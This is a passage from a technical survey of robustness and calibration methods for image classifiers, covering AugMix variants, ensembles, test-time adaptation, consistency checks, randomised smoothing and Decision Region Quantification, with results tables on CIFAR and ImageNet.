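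Some of the gain comes from the new layers. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, adding them to AugMix raised accuracy from 89.01% to 89.74%, and adding the search for hard blends raised it further to 90.67%.

Wang and colleagues got worse results when they let the search over augmentations also choose the strengths of the operations, such as the angle of a rotation. Their results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

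| What the search chooses | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| Blending weights (AugMax) | 78.52% | 64.02% |
| Strengths | 72.36% | 56.89% |
| Strengths and blending weights | 56.61% | 38.65% |

The last version lost more than 20 points on both kinds of image. AugMax's clean accuracy may be good because its search controls so little. The small search also keeps training fairly fast. An epoch on ImageNet took about 1.5 times as long as with AugMix, while ordinary adversarial training took about ten times as long.

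### Attacked images in the consistency loss

RobustAugMix, which Martínez-Martínez and Brown proposed in 2022, puts an attacked image in place of one of AugMix's two blends. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the original, a blend and the attacked image, the loss is

−ln p₀(y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂).

The correct label still applies only to the original image. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, changed the first term to −ln p₂(y), which applies the label to the attacked image. They call this version RTDA.

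Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the original, 0.90 on the blend and 0.30 on the attacked image. The consistency term is 0.218 before weighting in both methods. The label term is 0.05 in RobustAugMix and 1.20 in RTDA. In RobustAugMix, only the consistency term pushes the attacked prediction towards the correct class, and the network can also reduce that term by becoming less confident on the original.

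Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. They changed the contrast to simulate differences between scanners and measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The table shows RTDA's results.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Under attack | After contrast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
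| X-rays | Kept | 3 to 5 points below adversarial training under stronger attacks | Good Brier score |
| Mammograms | Kept | Best of all methods up to a budget of 8, then below 40% | Second only to training on contrast changes alone |
| Ultrasound | Somewhat lower | Above 70% under the strongest attack; RobustAugMix about 30% | Worse than AugMix and RobustAugMix |

The trade-off is clearest in the ultrasound results, where applying the label to attacked images gained about 40 points under the strongest attack but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images and robustness to contrast changes.

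The contrast test was easier than a test on a new scanner would be, because all the AugMix-based methods used contrast changes in training. Ordinary adversarial training did not, so the test put it at a disadvantage. The datasets are also small, with between 3,119 and 9,173 images each, and the attack budgets differ between datasets.

### AugMix inside adversarial training

A more direct combination is to train on attacked images and AugMix blends together. Yoo and Yoon did this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using FGSM with a budget of 8/255 to make the attacked images. The table shows accuracy.

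| Training method | CIFAR-10: corrupted | L2 attack | L∞ attack | CIFAR-100: corrupted | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5% | 22.3% | 1.5% | 41.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| AugMix | 84.8% | 29.3% | 0.4% | 57.4% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 75.9% | 30.8% | 5.5% | 47.5% | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Both | 84.6% | 37.1% | 1.6% | 56.0% | 11.4% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adding AugMix to adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost nine points and accuracy under the short L2 attack by six. But it removed most of the protection against L∞ changes, the kind used in the adversarial training. AugMix made the minima flatter on all three of Yoo and Yoon's measures, so greater flatness did not bring greater L∞ robustness here.

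Yoo and Yoon do not report clean accuracy for the two adversarially trained networks, and the adversarial training was weak. Accuracy was only 5.5% under a seven-step attack with the same budget, probably because the network had learned to resist only single-step attacks. By contrast, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison keeps about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Wang and colleagues combined AugMix with the stronger, PGD-based form of adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy only on clean and corrupted images.

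| Training method | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| AugMix | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| PGD adversarial training | 60.94% | 47.71% |
| PGD adversarial training with AugMix | 61.68% | 51.39% |

Adversarial training with PGD lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, and adding AugMix recovered less than one of them. AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 points when combined with adversarial training, compared with 14.2 points when used alone. Adding PGD training to AugMix to resist attacks therefore removes most of AugMix's benefit on corrupted images, at least with this network.

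Neither experiment shows whether augmentation would raise the robust accuracy of a strong adversarially trained model. The effect may depend on how else the model is trained. Yoo and Yoon cite earlier work in which mixup and Cutout improved adversarial robustness when combined with weight averaging, which replaces the final network's parameters with their average over the course of training.

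## Rescaling, averaging and checking predictions at inference time

Inference-time methods change how a trained network produces a label or a confidence. They could improve on augmentation alone, because AugMix networks still had a calibration error of 8.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and strong attacks fool them almost every time.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest method divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

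p = softmax(z / T).

The user chooses the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on held-out images. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With the logits of 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 84% to 63%. Changing T does not change the predicted labels or the decision regions.

A single temperature cannot correct a network that is slightly overconfident on clean images and very overconfident on corrupted ones. If the CIFAR-100 networks of Qin and colleagues were overconfident throughout, the ordinary one was 6.1 points too confident on clean images and 17.6 on corrupted ones. For the simplified AugMix network, the gaps were 4.5 and 10.9 points. If a temperature removed the clean gap and lowered confidence by the same amount on corrupted images, the ordinary network would still be 11.5 points too confident on corrupted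 images and the AugMix network 6.4, so augmentation would reduce some of the error that temperature scaling leaves.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested how such corrections interact with changes to training. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, including classifying wildlife photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. The shifted test images came from different places, scanners or populations than the training images. They compared ordinary cross-entropy against label smoothing, entropy regularisation, which rewards less certain predictions, and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. They did not train with AugMix or mixup.

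Without correction after training, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. After temperature scaling or a similar correction, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. A training method that only lowers confidence therefore seems to add little to temperature scaling. The same probably holds for much of mixup's effect on calibration. AugMix's better calibration on corrupted images came with a large gain in accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot provide.

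For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best calibration under shift by adding photographs of textures, which belong to none of the classes, to the held-out set. They added about a tenth as many images as the set already contained. These images presumably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every image and would explain why calibration on ordinary test images often got worse. Whichever correction was applied, networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch.

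### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of K networks trained separately:

p̄ = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ.

The networks make partly different mistakes, so their average prediction is usually more accurate than that of any one network. The ensemble's confidence is also lower than the average confidence of its members, unless they all predict the same label, in which case the two are equal. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in a two-class problem. The third network predicts "dog" with 60% confidence, so the average confidence of the three is 77%, but the ensemble predicts "cat" with only 70% confidence.

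Higher accuracy and lower confidence improve calibration if the ensemble members are overconfident, and worsen it if they are already underconfident, as mixup networks often are. The numbers below are made up to show the effect.

| | Hard-label networks | mixup networks |
|---|---|---|
| One network: accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| One network: confidence | 88% | 76% |
| Ensemble: accuracy | 83% | 83% |
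| Ensemble: confidence | 84% | 72% |
| Gap, one network | 8 points too high | 4 points too low |
| Gap, ensemble | 1 point too high | 11 points too low |

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues call this compounding underconfidence. They found it with label smoothing as well as mixup. The next table gives the expected calibration error of ensembles of four Wide ResNets.

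| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| mixup | 6.15% | 8.0% | 9.42% | 8.9% |
| CAMixup | 1.92% | 4.4% | 5.22% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.59% | 3.3% | 5.13% | 6.7% |
| AugMix with mixup | 2.71% | 4.3% | 6.86% | 7.6% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, mixup raised the ensemble's accuracy from 96.66% to 97.11% but made its calibration error almost eight times as large. On corrupted images, where ordinary networks are overconfident, mixup lowered the calibration error.

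CAMixup is their correction. After each epoch it compares accuracy and confidence on held-out images, class by class, and sets the mixing weight for class i to

λᵢ = 0 if accuracyᵢ > confidenceᵢ, and λ otherwise,

where 0 means no mixing. Only the classes on which the network is overconfident get mixup in the next epoch. In one run on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs got it in more than 80% of the epochs, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

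The correction worked best for BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. It cut BatchEnsemble's calibration error on clean images from 6.4% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.7% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100, both lower than for the same ensemble without mixup. For separately trained networks, it reversed only part of the damage to calibration. Wen and colleagues also tried temperature scaling on top of CAMixup, which improved calibration on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

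They expected AugMix to combine well with ensembles because it does not soften the labels. The results support this on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted images, but on clean CIFAR-100 images AugMix raised the ensemble's calibration error from 2.1% to 5.13%. The higher error could reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, since AugMix's consistency loss can keep confidence low when the blended images are hard to recognise.

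Augmentation can also make the members of an ensemble differ. In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) trained a BatchEnsemble of four ResNeXt networks with AugMix-style blends and no consistency loss. They gave each member a different augmentation severity, from 1 to 4, and compared this ensemble with one whose four members all used AugMix's default severity of 3.

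| Test images | Different severities: error | Different severities: ECE | Same severity: error | Same severity: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 11.6% | 4.30% | 11.4% | 4.39% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 34.0% | 10.2% | 34.3% | 10.7% |

The differences are small enough to be chance. On clean images, different severities slightly lowered the expected calibration error but raised its root-mean-square version. Averaging itself had a larger effect. With an eighth of the training images left unaltered, a single AugMix network had a calibration error of 7.41% on clean CIFAR-100 images, and an ensemble had 4.95%. The mechanism predicts this reduction for members that train on hard labels and end up overconfident.

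Temperature scaling can come before or after averaging. Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling each member first gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the ensemble was often better on ordinary test images. If every member is calibrated on ordinary images, their average is somewhat underconfident on those images. On shifted images, the same effect of averaging may offset the usual overconfidence.

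### Averaging over altered copies

Test-time augmentation needs only one network. It averages the network's predictions for B altered copies of the input:

p̄(y|x) = (1/B) Σᵢ p(y|aᵢ(x)),

where each aᵢ is a random alteration. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, used AugMix blends as the copies. For a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging lowered the error from 9.2% to 7.3% on clean images and from 22.5% to 19.9% on corrupted ones.

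On ImageNet-C, averaging made all four networks tested worse. One was a ResNet-50 whose mCE rose from 53.6 to 55.2 even though it had been trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. One possible reason is that the alterations remove more detail from images that are already badly degraded.

Averaging did better on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, where it lowered the same network's error from 96.1% to 93.5%. But it is slow: a prediction took 0.77 seconds with 64 copies, most of it spent making the copies, and 0.06 seconds with four.

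### Adjusting the network to its input

Other methods change the network itself before it predicts. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each internal feature x:

x̂ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns γ and β. At test time, μ and σ normally come from the training images, but a corruption can change the feature's actual mean and standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training images, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on foggy images. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the mean for foggy images, but normalizing it with the training statistics gives 3 instead of 1.

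In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-estimated μ and σ from 32 unlabelled images with the same corruption, without retraining. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Training statistics | Re-estimated statistics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 48.7% | 9.5 points |
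| AugMix | 48.3% | 56.7% | 8.4 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 58.1% | 63.3% | 5.2 points |

The AugMix network gained almost as much from re-estimation as the ordinary one, so the two methods seem to correct largely different errors. Re-estimation helped less when DeepAugment was added to the training.

The method needs a batch of images that share the same corruption, such as consecutive frames from a car driving through fog. It can also lower accuracy when the corruption hardly affects the network. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at medium severity, re-estimation raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33% to 62% but lowered it on brightened images from 90% to 83%. When Benz and colleagues tried the method on attacked images, robustness fell.

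With a single test image, its own statistics are too unreliable to use alone. A common compromise gives them a weight of 1/17 and the training statistics 16/17. MEMO combines this adjustment with a change to all the network's parameters. It makes altered copies of the test image, averages the predictions as above and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y).

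The adjusted network then classifies the unaltered image.

This entropy splits into two parts that show how closely MEMO resembles AugMix training:

H(p̄) = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + JS(p₁; …; p_B).

The second part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from AugMix's consistency loss. If two copies get the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the average of their entropies is 0.325 nats and the divergence is 0.368, which add up to 0.693. Each prediction is fairly confident, so more than half of the total comes from their disagreement.

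AugMix adds a cross-entropy term that favours the correct label. MEMO has no label for a test image, and its other term favours confidence in any class. If the network predicts the same wrong class for the copies, the step strengthens the mistake. In preliminary experiments that kept the changes from one image to the next, the network tended to end up giving every input the same label with maximal confidence.

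The table compares these methods by mCE on ImageNet-C. Tent keeps updating the normalisation layers with each batch of 64 test images to lower the entropy of its predictions.

| Method | Ordinary ResNet-50 | DeepAugment with AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Averaging over copies | 77.9 | 55.2 |
| Statistics adjusted with one image | 71.4 | 51.3 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 49.8 |
| Statistics adjusted with 256 images | 61.6 | 45.4 |
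| Tent | 54.4 | 43.5 |

Every method that helped the ordinary network also helped the augmented one, but only about half as much in absolute terms. MEMO improved the augmented network by 3.8 points. The one-image adjustment alone accounts for 2.3 points, so the gradient step added 1.5, the same as for the ordinary network. Using many images with the same corruption helped much more. On ImageNet-A, where the images share no corruption, both multi-image methods made the augmented network slightly worse.

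### Consistency checks

Altered copies can also serve as a test of a prediction. If the label changes when the image rotates by two degrees, the prediction looks unreliable. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared such a test with plain confidence. They changed each image in six mild ways: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

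C = ½S + ½(1 − D),

where S is the share of changes that keep the label and D is the average absolute change in confidence. An image that keeps its label under five of the six changes, with an average shift in confidence of 0.10, scores 0.87.

On clean images, the score was worse than confidence at separating right from wrong predictions. For convolutional networks with pretrained features, its AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for confidence (a difference of 0.057, 95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). The check also took 8 to 15 times as much computation. For networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller (0.904 against 0.920). Averaging predictions over flipped and shifted copies did better than either, with an AUROC of 0.939.

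The reason lies in what has to happen for a label to flip. Let γ be the logit margin on the original image and Δ the list of changes in the logits. If a rival class j overtakes the predicted class i, their gap was at least γ and has fallen to zero or below. Therefore

γ ≤ Δⱼ − Δᵢ ≤ |Δⱼ| + |Δᵢ| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The last step holds because the sum of the absolute values of two numbers is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the pair. For example, closing a margin of 2 requires the logits to move by at least √2, or about 1.41. Lowering the predicted class's logit by 1 and raising the rival's by 1 achieves this minimum.

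Whether a label flips thus depends on the margin and on how far the logits move. The original prediction already contains the margin, so Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins. They found that the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, almost the same as chance.

A stable prediction can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one ResNet-18 was 63% accurate, but its predictions stayed the same under 91% of the changes. In another experiment, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from CIFAR-10's training set. The network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, yet its predictions for them stayed the same under 82% of the changes.

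The study did not include AugMix networks. AugMix probably stabilises wrong labels as well as right ones, so a consistency check may be even less informative for these networks.

### A certificate against mild changes

The flip inequality also gives a guarantee that needs no labels and no altered copies of the image under test:

1. Take n calibration images, apply the six changes to each and record R = √2 times the largest movement of its logits.
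2. For a chosen risk β, let q be the m-th smallest of these values, with m = (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up.
3. Certify a new image if its margin exceeds q.

A certified image can flip only if its own R exceeds q. With 1,000 calibration images and β = 5%, m is 951. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands above the 951st is at most 50 in 1,001, or just under 5%. Doubling all logits doubles both the margin and q, so inflating a network's confidence does not produce more certificates.

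In 84 runs at β = 5%, the rule certified 23.2% of the images, and only 0.02% of all images were both certified and flipped. The certified images were 98.9% accurate, against 82.6% for the rest. Coverage ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. AugMix might increase coverage if it reduced logit movement more than it reduced the margins. The guarantee covers only the six changes used in calibration, so it does not bound the distance to the nearest error. It can also fail if the test images differ from the calibration images.

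### Consistency under attack

Confidence is unreliable on attacked images, because PGD can make the network very confident in the wrong class. The table shows how well each score separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images when the attack was not designed to evade the check. A table value below 0.5 means that attacked images tend to score higher than clean ones.

| L∞ budget | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of consistency score |
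|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

Blurring or compressing an image partly removes an adversarial attack or random noise, so the predicted label often changes. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, a consistency score based on blur alone detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the logit margin. Using this in practice requires knowing which corruption to expect. When Kalita and Singh used other families of corruption to learn how to combine consistency with confidence, the gain on noise almost disappeared.

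An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the attack. The adaptive version of PGD that Kalita and Singh tested maximises

(loss on the true label) − λ · (instability under the six changes),

where a larger weight λ makes the attack favour images whose wrong label is stable.

| L∞ budget | λ | Successful attacks | AUROC of consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
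| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At λ = 5, the attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but few attacks still change the label. The middle setting, λ = 1, is more useful to an attacker. With a budget of 8/255, 86% of these attacks succeed and the check is not much better than chance. Kalita and Singh tried only this one objective, with 20 steps, and do not claim adversarial robustness. A stronger attack could well combine a high success rate with stable labels.

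### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns noise augmentation into a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain length. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, train a network f on images with Gaussian noise. At test time, they add fresh noise to many copies of the input and let the network's labels for the copies vote:

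g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g.

Suppose f assigns class A to a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker shifts x by δ, every noisy copy also shifts by δ. The vote still goes to A if f assigns A to more than half of the shifted copies. The proof uses no information about f except p, so it must hold for the worst f consistent with p.

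The worst f, the one that makes A lose the most votes, gives A to points that are common in the old cloud and rare in the new one. The ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's rises steadily in the direction of δ, so this f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and labels everything before it as A and everything beyond it as another class.

Along the direction of δ, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. For A to have a share p of the old cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move it lies at σ · Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ from the new centre, and the share of A is

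Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds one half as long as the move is shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.326 = 0.58. An attack of length 0.5 would leave A with at least 63% of the vote, and one of length 0.58 could reduce it to half. The radius is slightly larger than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR images. The guarantee is weaker against L∞ attacks. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally reaches the radius at about 2.7 grey levels per value, a third of the usual budget of 8.

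Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with their error rate μ in place of 1 − p, to calculate the distance to the boundary from errors under noise. Their result was exact only for a linear classifier. Here the formula gives a lower bound on the distance at which the vote can change, and it holds for any network because a flat boundary is the worst case. The bound doesn't apply to the network's own label, so the network f may still have an error very close to x.

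In practice, p is estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Larger radii need stronger noise, which reduces accuracy. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on 500 ImageNet images.

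| Guaranteed radius | Accuracy without attack | Correct and guaranteed | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A vote among 100 copies, which gives no certificate, took 0.15 seconds but was too close to call for 12% of the images.

The theorem holds however the network was trained, but noise augmentation helps by raising p. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97 on a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, so the noisy copies lie far from any clean image, and a network trained only on clean images may misclassify them.

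An AugMix network could serve as f, and it would get a guaranteed radius wherever its labels were stable under Gaussian noise. The guarantee would come from the Gaussian vote, not from AugMix, because an ordinary AugMix network labels the image only once and its training guarantees nothing about inputs it has not seen.

A vote among AugMix blends would not help either. The proof needs the copies of x and of x + δ to overlap in a known way, as they do when the copies are made by adding Gaussian noise. The blends of a CIFAR image fill at most twelve dimensions out of 3,072, and the blends of an attacked image generally form a different set that barely overlaps the first. A network could therefore give class A to every blend of x and class B to every blend of x + δ, however small δ is, so even a unanimous vote at x would guarantee nothing at x + δ.

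Smoothing can cover richer changes than pixel noise if the Gaussian noise is added to the input of an image generator. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generator to produce altered images from a short list of numbers and adds the noise to those numbers. The prediction is the classifier's most common label across the generated images. As with pixel noise, the clouds of noisy samples around nearby points overlap, but the guaranteed radius is a distance in the generator's input, so it covers only the alterations that the generator can produce.

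## Searching the neighbourhood of an image for a confident class

Some inference-time methods search near the input for a single image that the network labels with high or stable confidence, instead of averaging over random copies. They follow the network's gradients, as an adversarial attack does, but with this different goal.

### Raising confidence in the predicted label

The simplest search keeps the label that the network has already chosen. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, add a change γ to every input before classifying it:

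g(x) = f(x + γ), where γ minimises the cross-entropy L(f(x + γ), ŷ),

and ŷ is the label that the network f predicts for x. An attack lowers confidence in the correct label, so they expected a change in the opposite direction to counteract it. Their method takes two gradient steps, each moving every pixel value by 0.15, or about 38 of its 255 steps. It needs no training and hardly affects accuracy on clean images.

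Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the accuracy of five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks rose by about 19 percentage points on average. The best network's accuracy rose from 60.53% to 79.21%.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, reply that raising a network's confidence in its own prediction does not change that prediction. g has the same decision regions as f, so any attacked image that fools f also fools g. The measured gains can only come from making such images harder for the attack to find.

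A linear classifier with two classes shows how this happens. Let the margin s(x) = w·x + b be positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". The two steps add 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights to a positive margin and subtract the same amount from a negative one. If that amount is 20, a margin of 1 becomes 21 and a margin of −1 becomes −21, but the boundary at s = 0 does not move. The gradient of the cross-entropy is more than 300 million times smaller at a margin of 21 than at 1, so PGD stalls.

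Croce and colleagues then attacked the best network with RayS, which uses only the predicted labels. Accuracy under RayS was 66.6% both with and without the added change, and a gradient attack reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. Prediction took eight times as long with the method.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that anything that fools the original network also fools theirs. They considered an attacker with full knowledge of the defence unrealistic and gave more weight to attackers who can only query the network. But RayS needs only queries, so the method protects only against attackers who rely on confidence scores or their gradients.

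Hedge Defense changes the image to raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions are easier to disrupt than right ones. This search can change the predicted label, but it did not reliably improve accuracy under attack when Croce and colleagues tested it on three adversarially trained networks. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on one, rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on another, and stayed at 59.2% on the third. All nine defences in their study were less robust than first reported, and four weakened the underlying network.

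### Decision Region Quantification

Schwinn and colleagues compare the stability of the classes found near an image and predict the most stable one. Their method, Decision Region Quantification (DRQ), has three steps. As before, F(x) is the predicted label, fᵢ(x) is the probability of class i, and f(x) is the confidence.

1. **Calibration** sets the search radius ε to the distance of the nearest input that gets a different label with confidence of at least c:

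 ε = min { ‖x̃ − x‖ : F(x̃) ≠ F(x), f(x̃) ≥ c }.

2. **Exploration** looks within ε of x for the input x̃ᵢ that gets label i with the highest confidence. It does this for every class and drops the classes for which it finds no input.

3. **Quantification** searches a smaller ball around each x̃ᵢ for the lowest probability of class i. The prediction is the class whose lowest probability is highest:

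 F_DRQ(x) = arg maxᵢ min { fᵢ(x̂) : ‖x̂ − x̃ᵢ‖ ≤ αε }.

For networks without adversarial training, c is the confidence in x itself. All three steps use attack algorithms. Calibration uses one that searches for the smallest successful change, exploration uses PGD towards class i, and quantification uses PGD away from class i.

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" because the image lies in a small, isolated region of that class. Along a line through the image, the probabilities are the same in both directions and change evenly between the distances in the table.

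| Distance from the image | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 and beyond | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The nearest input with at least 80% confidence in "cat" is at distance 1, so ε = 1. Within that radius, the image itself has the highest confidence in "dog", and the input at distance 1 has the highest confidence in "cat". With α = 0.5, quantification searches within half a unit of each. The probability of "dog" falls to 0.40 and that of "cat" to 0.60, so DRQ changes the label to "cat".

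The choice of α matters, as the same calculation for other values shows.

| α | Lowest probability of dog | Lowest probability of cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At α = 0, DRQ compares only the two peaks, which calibration has made equally high. At α = 1, each ball reaches the other class's peak, and the two classes tie again. The gap is largest at 0.5, the value that Schwinn and colleagues chose after preliminary experiments.

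An image of a real dog near the edge of the "dog" region would keep its label. Suppose the probabilities to the right of the image are as before, but to the left "dog" rises to 0.90 at distance 0.5 and 0.95 at distance 1, and keeps rising. Exploration now finds the highest probability of "dog" at distance 1 on the left, and the lowest probability of "dog" around that point is 0.90. The corresponding value for "cat" is still 0.60.

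Schwinn and colleagues also prove, for two classes, that DRQ weakens isolated peaks of the wrong class. Suppose the image lies at the bottom of a dip in u, the probability of the correct class, and that u curves upwards there at least as steeply as μ times the squared distance from the image. DRQ with α = 0.5 then raises u by at least με²/4, and the guaranteed increase is smaller for every other α.

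This guarantee is weak. The theorem requires the dip to keep this shape out to a distance of 2ε, where u would have risen by at least 4με². Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the guaranteed rise is at most (1 − u)/16. A rise this small can ensure a change of label only if the network's original confidence was below about 53%. DRQ may still overturn more confident predictions, as in the example.

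### Results after AugMix and DeepAugment

Schwinn and colleagues applied DRQ to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. The table shows accuracy with ordinary prediction and with searches in the two norms. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Test images | Ordinary | DRQ, L2 | DRQ, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.08% | 95.28% | 95.07% |
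| CIFAR-10-C | 81.33% | 81.88% | 81.61% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 74.93% | 87.66% | 74.00% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted | 92.08% | 92.61% | 91.65% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet-C | 56.86% | 57.48% | 56.48% |
| ImageNet-A | 3.76% | 4.5% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 46.8% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet, rotated | 53.59% | 56.73% | 54.03% |
| ImageNet, shifted | 70.83% | 71.54% | 70.21% |

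On corrupted images, the L2 version gained 0.55 points on CIFAR-10-C, or about one more correct image in 180, and 0.62 points on ImageNet-C. Benz and colleagues improved a similarly trained network far more on ImageNet-C by re-estimating normalisation statistics from a batch of images.

The large exception is rotation by up to 20 degrees in either direction, where DRQ halved the error on CIFAR-10. The gain depended heavily on the norm and the dataset. The L∞ version slightly lowered accuracy on the same images, and the L2 version gained only 3.1 points on ImageNet. The L∞ version was worse than ordinary prediction in five of the eight tests with corrupted, rotated, shifted or unusual images.

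Schwinn and colleagues suggest that a network needs some robustness before DRQ can add to it, and augmentation may have provided that robustness. They found that DRQ did not considerably change the accuracy of networks trained with neither strong augmentation nor adversarial training. The search radii for these networks were orders of magnitude smaller than for adversarially trained ones.

With DRQ, the augmented CIFAR-10 network kept 84.49% accuracy against an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, but attacks designed against DRQ reduced its accuracy to 0%.

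### Results after adversarial training

DRQ improved the robustness of adversarially trained networks to attack. For these networks, Schwinn and colleagues skipped calibration and set the search radius on CIFAR images to 16/255 in L∞ or 1 in L2, twice the perturbation limit used in training. The table gives accuracy under the strongest of several attacks on each image.

| Network | Ordinary | DRQ, L∞ | DRQ, L2 |
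|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training (Wong) | 43.37% | 48.52% | 43.39% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training (Gowal) | 61.51% | 64.41% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training (Rice) | 66.77% | 75.16% | 72.65% |
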